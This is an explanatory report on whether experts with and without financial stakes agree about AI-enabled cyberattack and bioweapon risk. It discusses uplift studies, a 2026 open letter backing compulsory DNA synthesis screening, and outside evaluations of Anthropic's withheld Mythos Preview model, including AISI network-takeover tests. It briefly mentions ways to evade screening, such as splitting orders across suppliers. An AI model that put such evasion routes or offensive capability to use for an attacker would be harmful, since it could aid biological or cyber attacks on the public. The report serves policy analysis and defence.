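# Do Experts Inside and Outside AI Companies Agree on Cyber and Biological Risk?

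## What experts can agree on, and what counts as a financial stake

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build large AI models warn that people could use those models to break into computer systems or make biological weapons. In 2025, several of these companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help a novice make such a weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report reviews the science, and its advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international bodies.

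The companies that give these warnings also earn money from the models. A model powerful enough to be dangerous is also valuable to customers and investors, so people who hear the warnings have some reason to suspect advertising. However, the warnings also work against the companies' interests by inviting regulation. One check is to ask researchers who don't share the companies' financial interest. That check works only if it is clear exactly what the researchers agree on and who counts as not sharing that interest.

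### The two risks, and uplift

Cyber-offence risk is the risk that AI makes attacks on computer systems more frequent, cheaper or more damaging. For example, a criminal who cannot program could buy an AI tool that writes ransomware, which is software that locks files until the victim pays, and use it to attack a hospital. Bengio and colleagues report that underground markets already sell such tools.

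Biological misuse risk is the risk that AI helps someone make or release a harmful pathogen or toxin. For example, a person without laboratory training who keeps failing to grow a virus might describe the failures to a chatbot until its advice solves the problem. This person lacks tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to pass on in writing. Chatbots seem to supply some of it. On one virology troubleshooting test, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the specialists who took it. Some experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite still think that the need for equipment and regulated materials, and the difficulty of the procedures, would stop most novices.

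A cyberattack happens in software, where a model can do part of the work, and the attack often leaves records that investigators can read. A biological attack requires physical work with materials, and nobody can lawfully run a realistic trial of one, so researchers use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task when they add AI to the resources they already have. If 20 of 100 novices finish a laboratory task using the internet alone, and 30 of another 100 finish it using the internet and a chatbot, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Uplift depends on what people can do without the model as well as how they score with it, so a model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already owns the book.

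Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. RAND, a research institute, counts any gain in human performance, while the UK's AI Security Institute applies the word to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, which is not a measure of human performance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves "real uplift" for when a beginner becomes able to do the physical work, rather than just knowing more about it. The paper's laboratory pilot was too small to give a statistically significant answer.

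Measurements of uplift therefore range widely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. In a 2024 exercise with 15 teams, AI made no significant difference (p = 0.64, meaning that if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time). In a 2026 study, 57 novices working on a computer were about four times as accurate with AI as without it. These results are compatible because the models, tasks and people all differed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing such figures directly, and says uplift also depends on the attacker. A lone actor gains information but still has to carry out the work. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to act on what it learns. A state already has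 specialists and may gain less in relative terms, though a small gain there could matter more.

### Four claims that pass for one

"Experts agree that AI is a biological risk" could mean any of the following:

1. AI could help an attacker.
2. AI already helps attackers.
3. A catastrophe has some particular probability.
4. Some particular remedy is the right one.

Experts who agree that AI "could help" need not accept any of the claims further down the list. *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews with a dozen biosecurity experts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, shows how much people who agree on that first claim can still disagree. The interviews date from ChatGPT's early period, so the remarks about chatbots are dated. Nearly all of the experts accepted that AI of some kind could make biological attacks easier. Even the one who called ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" expected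 AI design tools to defeat today's synthesis screening, in which makers of made-to-order DNA or RNA check orders and customers for signs of danger.

The experts disagreed about whether AI had already made a difference. One thought that a language model could provide nothing a Google search would not turn up, while another saw knowledge barriers falling faster than expected. They also disagreed about the size of the danger. One had heard for 20 years that each new technology would make everyone a bioterrorist, and found the talk about AI "a little too alarmist", while another thought that AI had brought catastrophic pandemics closer. None of them gave a probability. Their remedies included safeguards inside the AI models, compulsory screening of DNA orders, public money for better screening tools, and faster development of medicines against unknown pathogens. A headline could truthfully report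 that the whole group agreed AI poses a biological risk, but readers would learn very little from it.

In cybersecurity, the difference between what AI could do and what it already does has been one of timing. Around fifty people from universities, industry and government met in Washington in July 2025 and broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI was so far "incremental, not transformative", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). Phishing and stolen passwords still paid well, so criminals had little reason to change, but the participants expected a shift. By November 2026 the FBI was warning companies that hackers had used autonomous AI tools against them in recent months, according to Raw Story's *'Seems like something': Questions swirl as FBI outage warning contradicts Trump officials* (2026).

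Present harm can be hard to classify even when the facts are clear. That same month, outages hit American banks, airlines and government systems. Bank executives and National Security Agency officials told Congress that the cause was a rush of software patches against flaws that AI had found, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. On that account AI's skill at finding flaws did real damage and no attacker was involved. Two experts could accept every detail and still disagree on whether this belongs under "AI already helps attackers". (It probably doesn't, but a survey respondent who had just missed a flight might tick the box.)

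### Who has a stake

A financial stake here means pay, shares, contracts or funding whose value depends on the success of AI companies or of firms that sell protection against AI misuse. The term describes someone's position and does not imply wrongdoing. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) uses a definition in which a conflict of interest tends to make a person's judgement less reliable, but stresses that a person can have one without acting on it. Identifying a stake does not settle how much less weight someone's testimony should get.

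Employees of AI developers have the most obvious financial stake. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026, its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in shares, an average of roughly $44 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026). Shareholders gain when buyers believe that the models are very capable, but lose if a government requires very capable models to wait for approval. An employee might therefore have a reason to overstate what AI could do for an attacker and a reason to resist the strictest remedy.

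Security vendors benefit when people worry about attacks. In *Stop asking whether AI can run an entire attack*, a sponsored article published by the trade site Cybersecurity Dive on 23 November 2026, DeBolt (2026) told security leaders to look at where AI changes the cost, speed or scale of an intrusion. The advice may be sound, but DeBolt is also president of Intel 471, which sells intelligence about such threats.

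DNA-synthesis firms have a greater financial stake in one remedy, compulsory screening, than in the risk itself. Compulsory screening would cost every firm something, but firms that already screen would benefit from their cheaper rivals having to pay too, and sellers of screening software would gain customers. The expert who dismissed ChatGPT in the 80,000 Hours interviews spoke of "screening that we do" and wanted federal investment in better screening tools. The interview is anonymous, so readers can't check whether that expert's employer stood to receive the money.

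University researchers may hold company grants or computing credits, which give them free use of a company's computers. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) likened large technology companies' place in academic AI ethics to the tobacco industry's funding of health research. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), most scientists know that they should declare payments and shares, but they differ over whether to declare past funding, privileged access to data or joint work with a company. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an AI policy article with seventeen authors and found that five had undisclosed company affiliations. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies that regulation might affect.

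Non-profits are the hardest to classify. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and the company matches employees' gifts of shares with more shares, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Some of this wealth may reach the groups that scrutinise AI companies, whose funding rules differ. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, takes money from large developers. Several others, including the Center for AI Safety, had published no policy on gifts from developers' employees when Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* compared them in early 2026. Journalists who report on this kind of stake can also have a faint one themselves. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient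 Giving, which Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* described as one of the two likely main channels for the new AI fortunes.

Critics can also have something to lose by changing their minds, such as a writer whose books, talks or consulting rest on the view that AI is overrated, or an academic known for that view. This can bias their judgement in the same way as a financial stake, and a declaration of shares and grants would not reveal it. It is not a financial stake in the sense above, because it does not depend on how well AI or security companies do.

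Here, an outside researcher is someone who does not work for an AI developer, get most of their funding from one, or hold shares in one. But financial stakes vary in degree. An Anthropic engineer with shares is at one end of the scale, a METR evaluator is near the other, and a professor who receives computing credits is somewhere between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is also hard to place. Its writers had full discretion over the text, but the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and much of its evidence on attackers' use of AI comes from the companies' own security teams. Outsiders who rely on those accounts may form correlated judgements, which tend to be right or wrong together because they rest on the same sources or incentives.

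A person's place on the scale also doesn't determine what they will say. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic and is the biggest funder of AI-safety non-profits. In early 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake, now worth billions, into a non-profit. He wants Anthropic and its rivals to "slow down and stop racing", according to a *New York Times* report excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026).

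### What each kind of evidence measures

An open letter shows how many people will sign a fixed text. Organisers publish the signatures but not the number of people who read the letter and declined, so a thousand names could represent most of a field or a small part of it. Open letters usually call for action, so they are mainly evidence of which remedies people support.

An opinion survey collects answers to the same questions from a defined group, so it also counts dissenters. Its usual weakness is a selection effect, a distortion caused by differences between the people who answer and those who don't. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the results will overstate how worried the field is.

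A Delphi study surveys experts anonymously over several rounds. They see each other's answers and reasons and may revise their own, so the final results measure opinion after an exchange of arguments. Answers may converge because the arguments are good or because experts do not want to stand out.

In a forecast, people give a probability that a defined event will happen by a set date. Forecasting is the natural way to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and anyone can score the answers afterwards. For a rare disaster, though, scoring can take decades, and a single outcome is little help in judging whether 1% or 5% was the better estimate. Some studies compare specialists with superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

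An evidence review assesses what the published studies support. This method suits the questions of whether AI could help attackers and whether it already does. A review need not propose remedies, and Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the strength of the evidence for each risk separately from its severity, which is useful because a risk can be grave even when the evidence for it is thin. It finds strong evidence of AI use in cyberattacks and fraud.

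Meetings give a less precise record of agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that more than fifty experts at a June 2025 roundtable "broadly agreed" that AI is reshaping biological risk. It gives no vote count and notes that participants do not necessarily endorse its policy options. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, paid for the meeting, and one of its staff wrote a briefing paper for it.

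The results of surveys, Delphi studies and forecasts can look very different depending on how they are summarized. Suppose five experts estimate the chance of a major AI-assisted attack within five years at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 40%. The median is the middle answer, 1%, and the person who gave it is the median expert. The mean is the sum divided by five, 8.9%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the most worried expert says 4% instead of 40%, the mean drops to 1.7% but the median stays at 1%. The spread is the range from the lowest answer to the highest, here 0.1% to 40%, a factor of 400. It would be accurate to report that the median expert puts the risk at 1%, but a reader could easily mistake that for agreement. The $44 million per Anthropic employee is also a mean. At least 400 early hires hold $100 million or more each, so the median employee probably has much less than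 $44 million.

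## The 2026 open letter on screening synthetic DNA

On 3 June 2026, two American think tanks published an open letter asking legislators to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. The letter is strong evidence that experts inside and outside the companies agree about what DNA sellers should do. It is weaker evidence that they agree about biological risk more broadly, because the signatories committed themselves to very little about AI itself.

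The signatories of the open letter ask Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and makers of the machines that produce DNA, to check their orders and customers and keep records (Foundation for American Innovation, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). They want Congress to act "this session". GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), a notice in a biotechnology trade magazine, names the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation as the main organisers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, describes the Institute as nonpartisan and the Foundation as conservative-leaning.

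Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had already introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) in January. The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write binding screening rules. The letter does not name the bill, but Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he hoped Congress would now pass it.

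Many of the biosecurity signatories already supported the bill. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) had praised it in February, and the center's director, Tom Inglesby, signed the letter in June. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton had also listed endorsements from Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, which make DNA to order, and from Aclid, which sells screening software. People from all three companies signed the letter. Wentzel saw it as a chance to show lawmakers that the AI industry was as concerned as the DNA sellers.

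### How screening works

A genome can be written down as a string of letters, and databases hold the genomes of many dangerous viruses for anyone to read. A person who has the text but no sample of the virus still needs physical DNA or RNA, and nearly everyone buys that from a specialist company. Screening takes place while the order is still text:

1. The customer sends the company a sequence and asks for it as DNA.
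2. Software compares the sequence with databases of known organisms. Under the US government's first guidance, from 2010, the software took each stretch of 200 base pairs, or DNA letters, and looked for its closest match, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) explains. If that match was unique to an organism or toxin on the federal control list, the software raised a flag. It also compared the proteins that the stretch could encode, because different DNA spellings can produce the same protein.
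3. The company checks that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the order. This can mean looking up publications, employers and sanctions lists.
4. The company ships the order, asks for more information or refuses. It can also report the customer to the authorities.
5. The company keeps a record, so that investigators can later trace a dangerous sequence to its buyer, even if no single order looked suspicious.

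Benchtop synthesizers print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no company sees the order. Federal guidance therefore recommends that the manufacturers of these machines identify dangerous sequences before the machine prints them, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide published alongside the letter, explains why the organisers chose DNA. Its writers and their research partners compared more than 200 places where a government might intervene, including the sale of pipettes and biosafety cabinets. An order for pipettes says almost nothing about the buyer's purpose, whereas a DNA order contains both a name and a sequence. There are also only about 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues,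 in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, likewise call synthesis a key choke point for proteins designed with AI. A chatbot can give advice and a design tool can propose a sequence, but neither can supply the molecule. (Someone who already has a live pathogen doesn't need to order a whole genome, and the guide treats live samples as a choke point of similar importance.)

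### What the signatories agreed to

Only a few sentences of the letter are about AI. One states that AI systems outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, probably a reference to the troubleshooting test on which o3 did well. This claim is about answering questions, not growing viruses. The signatories call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" but the trend "hard to dispute", and they see "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode.

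The signatories are definite only about the remedy, which is screening synthetic DNA. They accept that AI could help an attacker but take no position on whether it already does. They give no date for an attack and no probability of one, with or without screening.

They also write that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". Consistent with this, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that researchers synthesised poliovirus in 2002 and that private companies were developing screening software by the mid-2000s. Someone who thinks chatbots are useless to terrorists and someone who expects an AI-assisted pandemic by 2030 can both sign the letter without contradiction. The sentence probably made it easier for sceptics to sign, but it also means their signatures are little evidence of what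 they think about AI.

According to the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, the executives warned that "AI is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons", but none of the letter's signatories had agreed to that claim.

### Who signed

The letter has 127 published signatories, 69 in the main list and 58 under "Additional Signatories". The count below groups them by the first affiliation printed beside each name, so someone whose first entry is a past government job counts as a former official.

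| Group | Main list | Additional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies and their foundations | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| DNA-synthesis firms | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Biosecurity start-ups and other biotechnology firms | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Universities and research institutes | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| Former officials | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Non-profits and think tanks | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Technology founders, investors and writers | 4 | 1 | 5 |
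| Total | 69 | 58 | 127 |

University scientists are the largest group of signatories, at 41%, and people from AI companies make up only 9%. The order of the names makes AI companies seem more prominent, because five of the first six signatories run AI at a large company and more than two-thirds of the university scientists are in the additional list.

Several people fit two groups. Boaz Barak is both a Harvard professor and a member of OpenAI's technical staff, and the rule puts him with the AI companies. Christine Wormuth, a former Secretary of the Army, runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Counting everyone whose entry mentions a past federal post raises the number of former officials from five to eight. Three of the 52 university people also run companies, among them Richard Ebright, a Rutgers chemist who heads APY Therapeutics.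 The list doesn't include grants or shareholdings, so some of the others may not be outside researchers either.

The 22 signatories from non-profits also need a closer look. Six work for the two organisers or for the Foundation's sister organisation. Two more lead Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work and has backed Fourth Eon, a screening start-up whose chief scientist also signed. Sentinel Bio staff wrote the Institute for Progress guide, and they disclose both their employer and the funding.

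GEN's notice uses the plural "AI skeptics", but Kapoor is the only signatory whose printed entry identifies him as a sceptic. The later discussion of expert reviews covers his reasons for doubting the larger claims about AI.

### What the names are worth

Altman and Kapoor both signed the letter, but this doesn't prove the danger is real, because signatories can disagree widely about how likely it is. One could put the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 20, a 500-fold difference, and both could still endorse every sentence in the letter. Estimates of how much screening would reduce the risk have to come from forecasting studies.

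The names are better evidence that support for compulsory screening extends well beyond the people who would profit from it. But, as is usual with open letters, nobody outside the organising groups knows how many people declined to sign. Six of the 52 university signatories are at Rutgers, and three signatories list a role in Biosafety Now, which campaigns for tighter control of risky pathogen research. This suggests that the text passed between colleagues. Some of the judgements are also correlated, since three signatories, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, James Diggans of Twist and Kevin Flyangolts of Aclid, co-authored the paper by Wittmann and colleagues that calls synthesis a choke point.

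The AI executives' signatures are weak evidence that they are concerned about biological risk, because screening would cost their companies almost nothing. The Senate bill applies to anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the equipment for making it, to people in the United States. Those sellers could owe up to $750,000 for breaking the rules, but the bill puts no duties on the developers of AI models. If screening works, it may also weaken the case for restricting the models. An AI company could therefore support the bill out of self-interest or for the good publicity, as well as out of concern.

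That week, OpenAI also published a plan for federal vetting of AI models. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once* describes the plan as stricter than a recent executive order from President Trump, but also as an attempt to look responsible. If OpenAI had only wanted to shift regulation onto DNA sellers, it would have had little reason to propose vetting for itself.

The DNA firms would have to obey the rules, but those that already screen stand to gain from a mandate. Twist and Ansa Biotechnologies, whose executives provided seven of the twelve signatures from synthesis firms, belong to a consortium whose members already screen.

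Some signatories said openly that the letter's purpose was political. Ben Brooks, an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wrote of "unusual bedfellows" and hoped the letter would "spur progress on the Hill", according to Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). Wanting to influence Congress is a good reason to sign, but it makes the letter a poor substitute for a survey of expert opinion.

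### Objections to compulsory screening

Opponents argue that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective and that compliance would burden small companies, according to Quartz. The complaint about subjectivity has some merit. The Institute for Progress guide concedes that no government has issued a sufficiently detailed standard, so companies screen against different databases. The bill would create an official list of sequences of concern, with regular updates and a way for the public to suggest changes. Regulators could start from the more than 1.1 million sequences that a voluntary consortium has already sorted. Officials would still have to make judgement calls about what to list, but every company would screen against the same list.

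The complaint about cost is weaker than it used to be. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, points out that companies can get several sequence-screening tools for free. Checking customers costs more. The Institute for Progress cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add 7% to 20% to the cost of a single order, and the AI-assisted check would add less than 2%.

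A subtler worry is regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists it among the main policy challenges, even though she favours enforceable requirements. AEI argues that uniform standards would work against capture. However, its paper draws on interviews with synthesis companies and with scientists who had already spoken in favour of screening laws, and these groups are not the most likely to complain about being squeezed out.

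The guide argues that a law is needed even though the largest firms already screen. Its writers had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to their co-working space without being asked any questions. They also cite a 2025 study in which many companies shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Critics disputed that study's methods, but the writers say that several unpublished studies support the general finding, and that publishing them would show attackers which companies to buy from. They may well be right, but outsiders cannot check the best evidence for a mandate.

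The hardest objection is that a determined attacker could evade screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), 王's Chinese account of an article in *Science*, reports that Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who signed the letter, made this point about a federal screening policy released in November. He noted that the policy exempts very short sequences and that a buyer could divide an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who is not on the letter's list, added that the policy stops at the US border and that there are ways to alter pathogens without made-to-order DNA. The Senate bill would help with divided orders by creating a confidential system for comparing suspicious orders across companies. Hopkins thinks access to the American market could also push foreign firms to screen, and the guide reports that a German company upgraded its screening because customers wanted to qualify for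 US grants.

The organisers' broader reply is that screening doesn't have to be perfect. Sentinel Bio and the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande modelled an attacker who may be deterred at the start. An attacker who isn't deterred picks a supplier, either gets the DNA or gets caught, and may try again. In the model, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, because the attacker can go elsewhere. The benefit grows quickly once more than half of companies screen, and the writers set a target of 80%. The model assumes that attackers can't tell which companies screen. Its probabilities are also assumed, since there is no known case of anyone building a bioweapon from synthetic DNA.

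One example given in support of the argument is LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one. The example illustrates how uncertainty can deter crime, but it doesn't fit well with the model, in which 10% or 20% coverage is nearly worthless. The model is the better argument for a law, because it implies that voluntary screening would do little good until most of the industry adopted it.

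Few of these critics think screening is a mistake. Gronvall considers it necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Wormuth, explaining why she signed, called it one layer of defence among several. Their views are close, though only Wormuth signed, so not signing the letter does not necessarily mean opposing it.

### A statement about the risk itself

Unlike the June letter, NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* describes the danger at length and does not choose a particular remedy. Its 43 signatories write that AI is "likely to lower barriers" for people who want to cause harm with biology, and that it could help design pathogens worse than any in nature. They call the timing uncertain but say this could be feasible "within the next few years" without better safeguards, and that the result could be as damaging as COVID-19 or much worse.

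The statement is better evidence about views of AI, because a person who thought AI irrelevant to biological weapons could not honestly sign it. Its signatories also have less obvious stakes. Only one lists an AI company, Anthropic, as an affiliation, and only one lists a DNA-synthesis firm, Twist. They include the Harvard geneticist George Church and scientists from China, India, Nigeria and South Korea, whereas the June list is overwhelmingly American. But many of the statement's signatories work in biosecurity or AI safety, and people tend to enter those fields because they are already worried.

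Nine people, including Esvelt, Inglesby and Diggans, signed both texts, so the two lists are not independent samples of expert opinion. Kapoor is not among the nine, and none of the June letter's AI chief executives signed the NTI statement. Its signatories go much further in describing a catastrophe, but they give no probability for one. They ask governments, industry and others to develop "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches", which could cover almost any measure.

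### What happened to the bill

The screening bill that advanced after June was a different one, H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act. The House passed it in July, and it reached the Senate on 21 July, according to BillTrack50. It would support technical standards for screening without requiring anyone to follow them. On its page *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, the House Science Committee promotes the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation", although the letter's signatories had asked for regulation.

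H.R. 10197, a House bill closer to the signatories' request, followed on 31 August and was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. California legislators have also been considering a state requirement. The letter encourages states to act, but one signatory argued in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a patchwork of state rules would be easy to evade.

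On 5 November, the White House issued a policy on buying synthetic DNA. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters and keep records for at least eight years. Recipients who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It carries out an executive order from May 2025, so the open letter deserves little credit for it.

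Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer who signed the letter, called the change real progress, according to 王, but doubted that the federal standards institute would get enough money to do its part. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals remain outside the policy, and a later president could revise it. Closing that gap would require a law, but S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 had still not passed in mid-November, and NTI was asking for a combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

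## Company warnings about AI cyberattacks, and what outsiders found

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model that it would not offer to the public because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems. Outsiders have since confirmed much of what Anthropic said about the model's skill. They have had less evidence to judge how many dangerous flaws the model found, or whether attackers are about to do far more damage with models like it.

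### What Anthropic said about Mythos Preview

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company claimed that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands that the software's own developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three that developers had already fixed:

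- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
- A chain of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

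Anthropic could not describe most of the other flaws without helping attackers. For many of them, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its description of the flaw. Once developers fix a flaw and Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the description has not changed since April.

Anthropic expected other developers to build equally capable models soon, and feared that some would be careless about who used them. It therefore tried to give defenders a head start by giving access to the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The company promised them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It wanted better safeguards against dangerous outputs before releasing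 models of this class widely.

The restriction cost Anthropic some sales, though the free use also worked as a trial. Participants would later pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. By October, security professionals could apply for three levels of vetted access to newer models.

### The charge of marketing

Anthropic was rumoured to be preparing to sell shares, which gave people another reason to suspect that its warnings were advertising. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) reported a mix of alarm and scepticism. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, said the world had "no choice" but to take the threat seriously.

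Some critics said Anthropic had not proved its case. Davi Ottenheimer, president of the security consultancy flyingpenguin, complained that only seven of the roughly 250 pages in the model's documentation dealt with security. In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, he called the security story "ALL marketing and basically no evidence". Claw Times reported that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told *The Guardian* that Anthropic had not substantiated the model's abilities.

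Other critics accepted the abilities but doubted that they were new. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, argued that earlier models could already find flaws from scratch. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, reported that small, free, downloadable models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. But Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that AISLE's researchers already knew where the flaws were and gave the models only the relevant pieces of code. Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another AI security company, told Nolan that the hard part was locating a weak point among millions of lines of code, which Mythos had apparently done on its own.

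AISLE's result suggests that Anthropic's model is less special than it seemed and that the danger is greater. If free models can do even part of this work, withholding one model protects people less than Anthropic hoped. Nolan found that most analysts, including those who suspected a publicity stunt, thought AI's hacking abilities had become dangerous.

In the essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie took a position between Anthropic and its harshest critics. They thought the company was trying to act responsibly but had shown only a "highlight reel". They noted that its security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time. That is impressive, but the figure doesn't show how many false alarms the model produced before anyone selected findings for review. If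 a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them, which limits what a novice attacker could do with it.

One sceptic, Daniel Stenberg, leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program that comes with macOS and Windows. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) reported in May that Mythos had found exactly one vulnerability in curl. He saw no sign that the model was much better than earlier tools and concluded that the hype "was primarily marketing" (reproduced on bubbles.town). He had signed a contract for access to Mythos but never got to use it directly.

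Curl has had decades of careful review, so Mythos's poor results there are weak evidence of how it would do on sloppier software. Still, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that a release on 14 October would fix 22 flaws, including one that he rated high, only the third with that rating since 2021. He did not say who or what had found them. If they were already in the code in the spring, Mythos missed nearly all of them, which would support his low opinion of the model. But vulnerability reports had also become such a burden that curl's maintainers accepted none in July.

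There was no consensus about Mythos by mid-May, according to a *New York Times* report carried by The Star (2026). Few of the organisations that had used the model would discuss it, while people without access commented freely, so a survey of expert opinion at that point would mostly have measured what people thought of Anthropic.

### What the UK's tests measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was able to test Mythos Preview directly. AISI has no model to sell, though it depends on AI companies for early access to theirs. Its staff gave Mythos Preview access to test networks and told it to attack them.

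In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI also built a simulated company network on which a complete attack, from reconnaissance to full takeover, takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

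These results support both Anthropic and Newport up to a point. An earlier model could already get halfway through the attack, but Mythos Preview was the first to finish it. AISI did not examine the thousands of flaws that Anthropic said it had found in real software, so the programmer Simon Willison (2026) went slightly too far when he wrote that AISI had backed up Anthropic's claims about finding vulnerabilities. AISI also did not show that the model could beat a competent security team, because the test networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

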